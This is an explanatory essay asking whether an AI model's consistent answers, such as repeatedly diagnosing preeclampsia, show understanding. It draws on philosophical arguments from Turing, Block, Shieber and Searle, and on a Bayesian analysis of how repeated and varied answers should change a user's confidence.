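# Does the consistency of an AI model's answers show that it understands?

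## What is meant by consistency, reliability and understanding

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text a user supplies. People now ask these models medical, legal and technical questions, usually without being able to see how the model produced its answer. A common check is to ask again, and users tend to become more confident if the second answer matches the first. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists disagree about how much more confident users should be, and about what they should be confident of.

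Suppose a doctor describes a patient to a model: a woman thirty weeks pregnant with severe pain under the right ribs, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model answers that she probably has preeclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy that raises blood pressure and can damage the liver and other organs. The doctor opens a new conversation, enters the same description and gets the same answer. She does this twenty times in all, the model names preeclampsia every time, and the diagnosis is correct. (The patient comes from an experiment that Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, discuss at length; the twenty runs are imaginary.)

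This case raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether agreement over twenty runs is enough for understanding, so that any model that behaves this way must understand preeclampsia. The second is whether agreement is at least some evidence of understanding. It could be evidence without being proof, as a fever is evidence of infection. The third is whether agreement justifies the doctor in trusting the model, with this patient or the next. A doctor has good reason to trust a thermometer even though it understands nothing, so this question is separate from the other two.

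Inferring understanding from twenty matching answers also takes two steps. The first is from consistency to correctness: the model keeps answering "preeclampsia", so the patient probably has it. The second is from correctness to understanding: the model gets the diagnosis right, so it must have some grasp of the disease. The example stipulates that the diagnosis is correct, but a doctor treating a patient cannot do that.

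Real models are often less consistent than this one. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), a study of models that gather clinical evidence for themselves, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol five times on the same questions. The model gave an identical set of answers in all five runs on 29.7 to 74.9 percent of questions, depending on the benchmark and the mode of working. But its overall score hardly changed, with a standard deviation across runs of at most 0.4 points.

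Those two results need different terms. *Reproducibility* means getting the same output from the same input. *Consistency* is broader and means any agreement among a model's outputs, whether to the same question, reworded versions of it or related tasks. *Reliability* is the share of answers that are correct over a stated range of cases, so a model can be 95 percent reliable on pregnant patients and much less reliable on children. People who design psychological tests use "reliability" to mean the stability of a test's scores when someone repeats the test, which is better called *measurement reliability*. In *ClinSeekAgent* the overall score had high measurement reliability even where many individual answers changed from run to run.

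*Validity* is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. Ananya reports a well-known failure of validity in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, which was meant to test common sense, a model must work out what "it" refers to in a sentence. In one example, a tree has crashed through a roof and the owner must get "it" repaired. A model can pick the roof just because repaired roofs appear in texts more often than repaired trees. Such a test could give the same score every week and still fail to measure common sense.

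### How a model produces an answer

A model builds its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. It usually picks by *sampling*, which means choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can lead to different answers.

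A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly random sampling favours the most likely tokens. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, then at temperature T its probability is proportional to p^(1/T). Lowering the temperature therefore makes the most likely token even more likely, while raising it makes the probabilities more equal.

Temperature has a large effect on the chance that a model gives the same correct answer twenty times in a row. Suppose the diagnosis depends on a single token, and at temperature 1 the model assigns 0.9 to the correct answer, "preeclampsia", and 0.1 to one rival. The chance of twenty correct answers is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. At temperature 0.5 the odds rise from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, and the chance rises to about 78 percent. At temperature 2 the odds fall to 3 to 1, and the chance falls to about 0.3 percent. The network, with whatever it has learned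 about pregnancy, is the same in all three cases, so uniform answers partly reflect a setting that the operator chose.

At the lowest setting, usually labelled temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called *greedy decoding*. In principle, twenty greedy runs repeat the same computation and give the same answer, though real systems do not always achieve this. Hariprasad (2026) used temperature 0 in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* to remove random variation, so that any change in a model's answers had to come from the wording of the question.

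Repeated sampling can also reveal a near-tie between two answers, which a single answer cannot show. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), the researchers used language models as graders and reran each one thirty times on each of three diagnoses. The scores were mostly stable, but in some cases the runs split equally between a 3 and a 4. The paper attributes the variation to the default temperature and to the requirement that scores be whole numbers.

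Many current models also write pages of reasoning before they answer, and every token of that reasoning is sampled anew in each run. Two runs may then reach preeclampsia by different steps and in different words, so "the same answer" has to mean the same diagnosis.

### Kinds of consistency

Researchers have no common definition of consistency. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found definitions that were narrow, vague, conflicting or missing. Four kinds of consistency matter most here, and a model can show any of them and still give wrong answers.

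| Agreement between answers | Example | Consistent and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| To the same question | The doctor enters one description twice and gets "preeclampsia" twice | She gets "gallstones" twice |
| To a paraphrase | A clinical note and the patient's own plain account both lead to "preeclampsia" | Both lead to "gallstones" |
| To a logically related question | "Is the rose red?" gets "yes"; "What color is the rose?" gets "red" | The rose is white |
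| Across tasks | The model defines an ABAB rhyme scheme and writes a verse that fits it | It defines ABAB as rhyming couplets and writes couplets |

A model can be consistently wrong when asked the same question repeatedly. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) allows for this. It asks models each medical exam question ten times and sorts the results by whether the model was "sure" or "unsure" and whether it was right or wrong, with a separate column for "sure and wrong". Conversely, *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) notes that a single run can show that a clinical agent was right, but not whether it is consistent.

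A model can often repeat the same wrong answer when a question is rephrased. Hariprasad put each question to five small models in five styles, including formal, simplified and role-played versions, and measured consistency as the share of the five answers that matched the majority. Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion parameters, had the highest consistency, between 0.845 and 0.888 on three sets of questions, and the lowest accuracy, between 33.0 and 43.5 percent. On 77 of 200 questions based on the United States medical licensing exam, it gave the same wrong answer in all five styles. These models are tiny by current standards, so the rate is weak evidence about the best systems of 2026, but the results show that a model can be highly consistent while getting most answers wrong.

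Logical relations allow stricter checks. Novikova and colleagues list several: a model should reverse its verdict when a statement is negated, keep it when two interchangeable inputs are swapped, and accept that X leads to Z if it accepts that X leads to Y and Y leads to Z. *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency* (Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues, 2022), the source of the rose example, points out that a model may pass such checks and still be mistaken. The checks test whether the model's answers contradict each other, and answers can be false without doing so.

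Agreement across tasks seems to be the most demanding kind of consistency, because it requires a model to use a concept as well as recite it. Queloz and Beckmann cite a failure: GPT-4o explained correctly that an ABAB scheme rhymes the first line with the third, then offered "soft" as the rhyme for "out". Even this kind of consistency does not guarantee accuracy. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how uniformly models apply a concept across related prompts. Across 440 model-concept pairs, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes on medical questions, after controlling for benchmark performance. This pattern appeared only in comparisons between models. Within a single model, consistency did not predict which concepts would cause mistakes, so a doctor could not use it to identify the model's weak subjects.

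### Accounts of understanding

Knowing a fact seems to be different from understanding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives an example from Duncan Pritchard: someone who hears from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides knows why they rise and fall, but may have little idea how gravity produces them. Henk de Regt argued that a feeling of insight is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. If he is right, whether language models understand does not depend on whether they feel anything. A workable definition of understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another, shown by applying, explaining and extending what one has grasped. Philosophers disagree about which part of this definition is central, and so about what the doctor should look for.

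Some views of understanding stress grasping connections. For Jonathan Kvanvig, to understand a subject is to grasp the explanatory and conceptual links among pieces of information about it. Catherine Elgin adds that people who grasp such links can apply them to new cases and draw new inferences. Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, holds that we primarily understand real causal relationships in the world, and propositions only secondarily. On any of these views, the doctor would ask whether the diagnosis fits what the model says about the causes, course, complications and treatment of preeclampsia. On Grimm's view, a coherent account would count toward understanding only to the extent that its links match those in the disease itself.

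Alison Hills, in "Understanding Why", describes understanding as a cluster of abilities that she calls cognitive control. A person can accept on someone's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, and have only a dim sense of how the two claims are related. Someone who understands can use that relationship to draw a variety of inferences. To understand the diagnosis on this view, the model must be able to explain it and draw sound conclusions about patients who differ from the first. Sullivan, in "Understanding: not know-how", agrees that such abilities are part of understanding but finds the same abilities in ordinary knowledge. If she is right, the tests are still good, but passing them does not reveal a special practical skill beyond knowledge.

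A third account, which draws on James Woodward's work on causal explanation, ties understanding to knowing *what would happen if things were different*. The evidence comes from changing one detail of a case and seeing how the model's answer responds. If the doctor changes only the blood pressure, to normal, the diagnosis from a model that is sensitive to what matters should shift somewhat towards a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts, which can also cause pain under the right ribs. If she changes only the patient's name, the diagnosis should stay the same.

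Wilkenfeld argues in *Understanding as Compression* that understanding something means holding a compact "representational kernel" and being able to generate the information one needs from it. A student who has compressed arithmetic into a rule can do sums that are not in any textbook. If a model correctly diagnosed far more combinations of symptoms than it could have stored, that would be evidence of compression. Finding a compact rule inside the model would be evidence too. This account is compatible with an emphasis on connections. *Compressing Graphs* (2023) proposes that the content of understanding has the form of a graph, a network of linked items, which can itself be compressed.

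Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding depends on how it was acquired. Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every falsehood in a bad history book into a truth, and he holds that this reader could come to understand the history. Pritchard and others reply that understanding has to come from a reliable source or method. On Pritchard's view, judging whether a model understands requires knowing how it came to give accurate answers, even if those answers pass every test.

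Under these accounts, behavioural evidence of understanding requires the doctor to change the input, such as by asking a related question, altering a finding or describing an unfamiliar patient. Entering the same description twenty times therefore doesn't provide that evidence.

### What could lie behind the same correct answers

A model's *internal basis* is whatever inside it produces its answers. At least four kinds of basis could yield "preeclampsia" on all twenty runs.

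The simplest is a *stored answer*. This case, or a close copy, may have been in the model's training text, and the model may have stored the diagnosis that went with it. Queloz and Beckmann describe a small network that learned a form of addition and seemed at first to have only memorised its table of examples. Philosophers have imagined an extreme version, a machine that looks up every reply in a giant table.

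A *shortcut* is a cue that correlates with the right answer in the cases seen so far but does not make it right. In another experiment that Queloz and Beckmann report, researchers trained the language model GPT-2 to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. It did so reliably, but it used actors' names as cues, and replacing a name with one associated with the opposite verdict often changed its classification. A medical model might similarly respond to a stock phrase that exam writers use when the answer is preeclampsia.

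The model might instead rely on a *patchwork of rules of thumb*. To add 36 and 59, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku used one pathway that estimated the sum at about 92 and another that computed the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. Neither would have been enough alone, so Queloz and Beckmann warn against concluding that a model lacks understanding just because researchers find a crude rule inside it.

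Finally, a model may use a *general procedure*, which works across a range of cases because it follows the structure of the problem. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes eight months after June. It converts June to 6, adds 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February.

These bases can coexist in one model, and the borders between them are not sharp. The differences show when the next patient doesn't fit the familiar pattern. The model may have no stored answer that matches her case, and if it uses a shortcut, it will rely on the same cue even where that cue is misleading. The patchwork should work to the extent that its rules still fit together. A general procedure is most likely to work, provided the model applies it to her case. Queloz and Beckmann give examples of models in which a sound procedure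 was present but went unused or was overridden by cruder ones.

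## Arguments over whether right answers are enough

Some philosophers hold that a machine thinks or understands if it answers well enough over a wide enough range of questions. If they are right, the doctor can learn all she needs from the model's answers, without looking inside it. Their opponents describe imaginary machines that answer perfectly but understand nothing. Most of these arguments predate language models, and the philosophers write about thinking, intelligence or understanding, but they all ask whether right answers are enough, regardless of how the machine produces them.

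### The case for judging by behaviour

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaces the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if the judge can do no better than guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that Turing thought the original question "too meaningless" to deserve discussion. The game gave people something definite to argue about.

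Turing did not think one successful conversation was enough. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quotes a 1952 radio interview in which he supposed that each jury would judge many times and would sometimes face a real man. Turing also treated success in the imitation game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, because a machine might think so differently from a person that it would fail.

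Philosophers have mostly asked whether passing the Turing test guarantees thought, but some have asked whether it is evidence of thought. James Moor argued in 1976 that a pass is good inductive evidence, though later discoveries could overturn it. Douglas Stalker replied that a pass was better explained by the machine following a computational procedure. Moor answered that "it thinks" explained the result at least as well. The doctor is in a similar position, since she too has a run of good answers and more than one possible explanation for them.

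Shieber explains the dispute over Turing's test by comparing intelligence to fluency in Italian and to a cold. People who accept the test think intelligence is like fluency. Nobody can fake an hour of perfect Italian, because speaking it that well is all there is to being fluent. Those who reject the test think intelligence is more like a cold, which a schoolboy can fake because being ill takes a germ as well as a cough. They agree that intelligence requires something besides the right behavior, but disagree about what it is.

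Daniel Dennett called Turing's test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking". He is best known for the idea of the *intentional stance*, which means treating something as an agent with beliefs and desires and predicting its behaviour on that basis. For example, a player can predict a chess program's next move without looking at its code, by assuming that the program wants to win and knows the rules, then working out what a rational player would do. If such predictions succeed reliably over a wide range of situations, Dennett thinks there is no further question of whether the thing really has beliefs.

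On this view, the doctor should ask whether assuming that the model knows about preeclampsia helps her predict what it will say about other patients. Twenty matching answers to one description don't help her much in answering this, because she can predict a twenty-first match by assuming only that the model repeats itself.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) also argue from behaviour to minds, but directly about language models. They start with ordinary observations of what ChatGPT does, such as answering questions and making suggestions. They then add that answering a question implies knowledge, knowledge implies belief, and action implies intention. They conclude that sophisticated language models have understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) describes this as a holistic approach, in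 which observers make sense of a chatbot by crediting it with many attitudes and abilities together.

Critics often respond by naming something a model lacks, such as a body or contact with the things its words refer to. Cappelen and Dever call these responses "Games of Lacks" and argue in each case either that models do have the missing feature or that having a mind doesn't require it, often by pointing to the variety of human abilities. They leave consciousness out of their claim.

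Much of Cappelen and Dever's argument depends on the premise that the model answers questions. A critic can accept that the model produces text that serves as an answer, but deny that it "answers" in the sense that requires knowledge. Cappelen and Dever defend the ordinary description against the charge that it is only metaphor or pretence. Even if they succeed, the first step of their argument lets the doctor conclude only that the model has knowledge. A model might know that the patient has preeclampsia, much as Pritchard's listener knows why the tides rise, and still have little grasp of the disease. Repetition also adds little to the argument, because one answer would imply knowledge as much as twenty do.

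### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argues against the view that intelligence is simply a capacity to respond sensibly. He grants for the sake of argument that its defenders can define a "sensible" reply, and he lets them require sensible replies to anything a judge might say, so that a machine can't qualify by luck. He then describes a machine that has this capacity but, he argues, no intelligence.

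The design relies on a time limit, say an hour. English has a finite number of words and a person can type only so many in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers works through them and records every conversation in which one party's remarks are sensible throughout. To keep the replies in character, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It repeats this process until the hour is up.

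Shieber points out that in 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy sketched a machine with a stored response to every possible input. They noted that it would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but wouldn't match the ordinary idea of thinking. Block's later version is more detailed, and he concludes that his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

This machine would pass much harder tests than repetition. The doctor could lower the patient's blood pressure, ask for an explanation or describe someone new, and the programmers would already have recorded a sensible reply to each. So if Block is right, no set of answers within the hour logically guarantees intelligence, however varied the questions.

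Block calls his conclusion *psychologism*, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. The processing need not be like a human's. If Martians traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, he would count them as intelligent even if psychologists found that their minds worked quite differently from ours. He also accepts that a machine with its own ways of learning and solving problems could be intelligent, whoever built it.

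Block objects to one way of producing replies, a very simple search through an enormous memory. His objection doesn't depend on the programmers having written the replies. He says the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident. So the fact that nobody writes a language model's replies in advance doesn't settle whether the model is intelligent, and Block would want to know how it produces them.

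One objection is that the table could not exist. Block considers an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about the concept of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

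Dennett suggested redefining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that this concedes his main point, because it adds a condition on what happens inside the machine. His reply seems right as far as definitions go. But the doctor is dealing with a machine that someone has actually built, and she could still ask whether good answers rule out a lookup table in practice.

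### How long a stored table could last

Shieber argues that right answers are enough to show intelligence. He agrees with Block that the lookup table is conceivable, so passing Turing's test doesn't logically entail intelligence. But he thinks a judge who talks to a machine can establish, with negligible risk of error, that it isn't using such a table.

The argument borrows from *interactive proofs* in computer science, in which a questioner tests a claim by asking questions that the other party can't predict. Suppose someone claims that two large networks have different structures. The questioner secretly picks one at random, redraws it to look unfamiliar, and asks which one it was. If the networks have the same structure, the other party can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly k times in a row is 1 in 2^k, so a long run of correct answers is very strong evidence that the networks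 differ.

Shieber applies similar reasoning to conversation. A judge draws k conversations at random from all the possible ones, and the machine responds sensibly in more than 75 percent of them. If the machine could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance of such a good result would be less than

e^(−k/16).

That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000, so the judge can infer a general capacity from a sample.

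The inference depends on sampling different inputs. When the doctor enters one description twenty times, she has sampled only one input, so k is 1 and the bound is a useless 94 percent. A one-line table pairing that description with "preeclampsia" would pass her test. The judge must also choose the questions independently. Shieber distrusts published demonstrations because someone who only reads the transcript can't rule out that the judge stuck to topics the machine handles well.

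A lookup table needs an entry for every conversation it covers, and the number of conversations grows exponentially with their length. Shieber uses Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character. Each extra character therefore doubles the number of plausible texts, so there are about 2^n texts of n characters. Even at one bit per entry, a machine with S bits of storage cannot hold the table once 2^n exceeds S, which happens when n is greater than log2 S.

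For S, Shieber uses a generous estimate of the storage capacity of the whole universe. He allows one bit for every cube with sides of 10^−35 metres, roughly the Planck length, a scale below which he argues that nothing could store information. This gives 10^105 bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could have affected us fills less than 10^79 cubic metres, so its capacity is less than 10^184 bits. He raises this to 10^200 to be safe. The critical length is then

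log2(10^200) = 200 × log2(10) ≈ 200 × 3.32 ≈ 664 characters.

Shieber rounds this to 670. At his figure of five bits per word, 664 characters are about 133 words, or 40 seconds of speech at 200 words a minute. The table below repeats the calculation for the other limits he considers, and for the much smaller memory of Llama-3.1-8B, assuming 16 bits for each of its 8 billion parameters.

| Storage in bits | Basis of the figure | Characters | Words | Speaking time |
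|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^200 | One bit per Planck-sized cube, rounded up | 664 | 133 | 40 seconds |
| 10^120 | The holographic principle, which limits information by surface area | 399 | 80 | 24 seconds |
| 10^90 | Seth Lloyd's estimate from the number of quantum states | 299 | 60 | 18 seconds |
| 10^1200 | A check in case the first estimate is far too low | 3,986 | 797 | 4 minutes |
| 1.3 × 10^11 | The parameters of Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 7 | 2 seconds |

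The result changes little when the assumptions change, because the critical length depends on the logarithm of the storage. If the table has to cover only half of all conversations, the judge needs just one more character. The length changes more with a second version of Block's machine, which stores a single reply to each remark the judge might make. Only the judge's words then increase the number of entries, so if the judge does half the talking, the conversation has to last about 80 seconds instead of 40.

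Block had anticipated an objection from physics, and suggested that if matter were infinitely divisible, the whole lookup table might fit inside a space the size of a human head. Shieber replies that the holographic principle limits how much information a region of space can hold, however finely matter divides. Shieber's argument about the physics is stronger, but Block's claim about the concept of intelligence requires only that such a table be logically possible.

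The calculation assumes that the judge can ask about anything. On a narrow subject, a table may be practical. If a doctor described every patient by twenty yes-or-no findings, there would be 2^20 possible descriptions, or about a million, and an ordinary computer could store a diagnosis for each.

The storage limit rules out only pure lookup, even in an unrestricted conversation. A shortcut such as "if the patient is pregnant and has high blood pressure, answer preeclampsia" takes up almost no space and covers an unlimited number of patients. A patchwork of rules can be compact too. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist with about two hundred lines of code. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it picked out the word "father" and returned a stock question about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

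ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore its limits, so probing questions can expose crude tricks. But these questions work because the tricks give bad answers, and Shieber's calculation doesn't guarantee that every unsound method will give bad answers. Block himself suggested that a small table combined with a bag of tricks might converse as well as most people. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, and accepts that some other argument against Turing's test might succeed.

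### The Chinese room

John Searle's argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) doesn't depend on how much a machine stores. It responds to work by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story of the kind these programs handled, a restaurant serves a man a burnt hamburger and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program can answer that he didn't, although the story doesn't mention it, because the program contains a representation of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

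Searle imagines doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for matching symbols between batches by shape alone and for choosing which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the batches contain background information, a story and questions about the story, and the symbols he hands back are answers. He becomes so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He is also given stories and questions in English, which he answers equally well. He understands the English stories but nothing of the Chinese ones.

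In the Chinese case, Searle does everything a computer running the program would do. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. Programs operate on symbols according to their form, and he thinks form alone gives the symbols no meaning. In his view, any meaning they have comes from the people who write the program or read its output.

The most common objection, the *systems reply*, is that the whole system could understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. He is only one part of that system, along with the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. Searle answers that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, the entire system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

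This answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand something, no system inside him can understand it either. Defenders of the systems reply can reject that assumption and say that he now contains two systems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the two are nothing alike, because the English one connects "hamburger" with hamburgers, while the Chinese one only connects one squiggle with another. But that describes what the man can tell about the symbols, and the two sides disagree about whether the system understands more than he does. Neither side has a decisive argument, and the intuition that the man understands no Chinese doesn't settle whether the system does.

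Other critics propose putting the program in a robot with a camera and limbs, to connect its symbols with the world. Searle replies that the man in the room could receive the camera's signals as more Chinese symbols and send back symbols that move the limbs, without knowing that he was doing either. Others propose a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by imagining that the man opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes to match the pattern of firing. He says that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern but not the causal powers by which a brain produces understanding.

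That last reply also applies to language models. The man could carry out their arithmetic with pencil and paper, even though they don't contain hand-written rules about restaurants. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, so at one multiplication a second he would take about 250 years to produce one token. The delay doesn't affect Searle's logic, but it makes the intuition less trustworthy, because nobody has experience of anything like this system.

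William Lycan raised a similar worry about Block's own examples. An observer the size of a molecule inside a human brain would see only molecules bouncing about and might find it absurd that they added up to anyone's experience. Block grants that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. He thinks his verdict on the lookup machine is more secure, because he can trace it to the extreme simplicity of the machine's processing.

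Block and Searle therefore disagree about what the doctor could learn by looking inside the model. Block thinks finding a giant table would show that the model wasn't intelligent, while finding something richer might be evidence that it was. He holds that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent. Searle thinks no discovery about the program could show that running it was enough for understanding, because a machine would also need causal powers equivalent to a brain's. He allows that an artificial machine might have such powers, but not merely because it ran the right program.

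Even so, Searle accepts behaviour as evidence in some cases. He says that if a robot behaved like a human over a large range of situations, it would be rational to assume that it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. We would give up that assumption once we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. People already know that a language model runs a program, so on his view its good answers aren't evidence of a mind. This makes his position a poor guide to choosing between models. On his view, a model that diagnoses thousands of varied patients correctly and one that gets most of them wrong both understand nothing, so the doctor would need some other way to decide which to trust.

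### The deflationist position

The present debate over language models repeats many of these disagreements. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses *inflationism* for the view that language models have mental states and *deflationism* for the denial of that view. It notes that most writers argue about a particular mental capacity, with Cappelen and Dever an exception because they defend inflationism so broadly. Queloz and Beckmann count Titus (2024) and Bender and Hanna (2025) among the deflationists. Deflationists hold that statistics and mathematics describe language models best. They say that a model only calculates likely next tokens from regularities in its training text, and that there is no need to call this "understanding".

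Deflationists can accept that the model names preeclampsia correctly twenty times. Text about patients like this one often contains the word "preeclampsia", so a system that has learned which words go together should produce it. Correct answers to new problems are harder to explain this way. One deflationist answer is that the model may succeed because the new case resembles old ones in enough respects to fit a pattern it has already learned.

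Another answer is that the reader supplies the meaning. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people on separate islands. It knows nothing about life on land, but it learns to predict their messages from statistical patterns and eventually takes one person's place. It can manage small talk, and if it answers a description of an invention with vague praise, the other person will take the praise as a real response. But when that person reports being attacked by a bear and asks how to defend themselves with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never learned what the words refer to.

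Current chatbots do give sensible advice about bears. A deflationist can reply that they have learned from far more text than passed along the islanders' cable, including a great deal about bears, so the emergency isn't new to them. This reply is plausible for bears but less convincing for problems that are less like anything in the training text, and outsiders can't easily check it when they don't know what that text contained.

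A deflationist could instead follow Searle and say that success on new problems is irrelevant, since good performance never amounts to grasping meaning. No test result could refute this position, but nobody could use it to predict how the model will do with the next patient. Cappelen and Dever add that concluding a model has no mind from a low-level description, such as "it is just predicting the next word", is a fallacy, which they call "Just an X". A description of a brain purely as neurons firing would also leave out understanding, yet people understand things. Queloz and Beckmann object instead that the same mathematical description fits both a model's good diagnoses and its absurd ones.

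How strong the deflationist position is depends on what "pattern-matching" means. Shieber's calculation shows that it can't mean looking up a stored reply to everything a user might ask. If it means relying on superficial cues, the position is a claim about how a particular model handles a particular subject, and the doctor can test that claim by changing the cues. If it means using anything a network can learn from text, including general procedures, then all language models match patterns, and some of them may understand preeclampsia by doing so.

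## How much a repeated answer should raise confidence

To choose between two explanations for the model's twenty matching answers, such as that it understands the question or that it is repeating a stored answer, the doctor needs to know how probable those answers would be under each explanation.

### Evidence as a ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. Arbital's *Likelihood ratio* gives the example of a murder. If Professor Plum would have used a knife with probability 25 percent and Mrs. White with probability 5 percent, a knife wound favours Plum over White by a factor of 5. The ratio changes the odds by multiplication:

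new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A detective who thought White twice as likely as Plum would now put the odds at 5 to 2 in favor of Plum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only through the likelihood ratio. So an observation that fits a hypothesis perfectly doesn't support it over a rival that fits equally well.

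Suppose, for illustration, that a model that understands preeclampsia and a model that has merely stored the case would each answer this description correctly with probability 0.99 on each run. The chance of twenty right answers is then 0.99^20, or about 82 percent, on either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the twenty answers don't change the odds of understanding versus memory, and neither would a thousand runs.

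Repeated answers are evidence against the possibility that the model is undecided. A model that named preeclampsia only half the time would name it twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts. Even five matching answers favour a steady model over an undecided one by about 30 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. Here the competitors to understanding are a stored answer and indecision, and repetition undermines only indecision. If the doctor began with 20 percent on understanding, 60 percent on a stored answer and 20 percent on indecision, she should end with about 25 percent on understanding and 75 percent on a stored answer, with understanding gaining only because indecision has been all but ruled out.

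The same reasoning applies to whether the diagnosis is right. Suppose 80 percent of a model's right diagnoses would stay the same across twenty runs, but only 40 percent of its wrong ones would. Agreement across all twenty runs would then double the odds that the diagnosis is right. If wrong answers were just as stable as right ones, agreement would not change the odds. Some models come close to that. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), a Gemini model reading eye charts was 96 percent self-consistent and 43 percent accurate.

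Researchers who overlook this make a statistical mistake. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, gives the example of someone who collects 1,000 outputs from one model and analyses them as if they came from 1,000 people. The resulting confidence intervals are far too narrow. The doctor's twenty runs likewise cover only one patient.

### Ten different patients

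Suppose she instead describes ten patients with different combinations of findings, some of whom have preeclampsia and some of whom don't. Again for illustration, a model that understands the disease gets each one right with probability 0.95, and a model using a shortcut does so with probability 0.60. Each right answer multiplies the odds in favour of understanding by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58. If the ten results are independent, the combined ratio is

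(0.95/0.60)^10 ≈ 99.

If the doctor began 20 percent confident that the model understands, or at odds of 1 to 4, the odds are now about 25 to 1, which is 96 percent. If she began at odds of 1 to 99, they are now only about even.

The figure of 99 depends heavily on the tests being independent. Ten similar patients are closer to one test than to ten. Suppose that after each right answer, with probability r, the next patient is so similar that the model is bound to be right again, whatever its method. Otherwise the next patient is a fresh test. If p is the chance of success on a fresh test, the probability of ten right answers is p × [r + (1 − r)p]^9. The table applies this formula to both hypotheses.

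| Chance r that the next question is a near-copy | Likelihood ratio after ten right answers | Confidence in understanding, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 96% |
| 0.2 | 35 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 9.4 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 35% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 28% |

Philosophers of science call this general idea the *variety-of-evidence thesis*. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, describe it as the claim that independent lines of investigation confirm a hypothesis more than replications of similar studies do, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found an exception in a model where unreliable sources answer at random. Repeated agreement from one source can then be valuable, because it suggests that the source isn't random. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, assumed instead that unreliable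 sources are systematically biased. The thesis held again in his model, although more independence did not always add more support. A shortcut is a systematic bias, so a doctor who suspects one is closer to Claveau's case and has good reason to prefer varied evidence.

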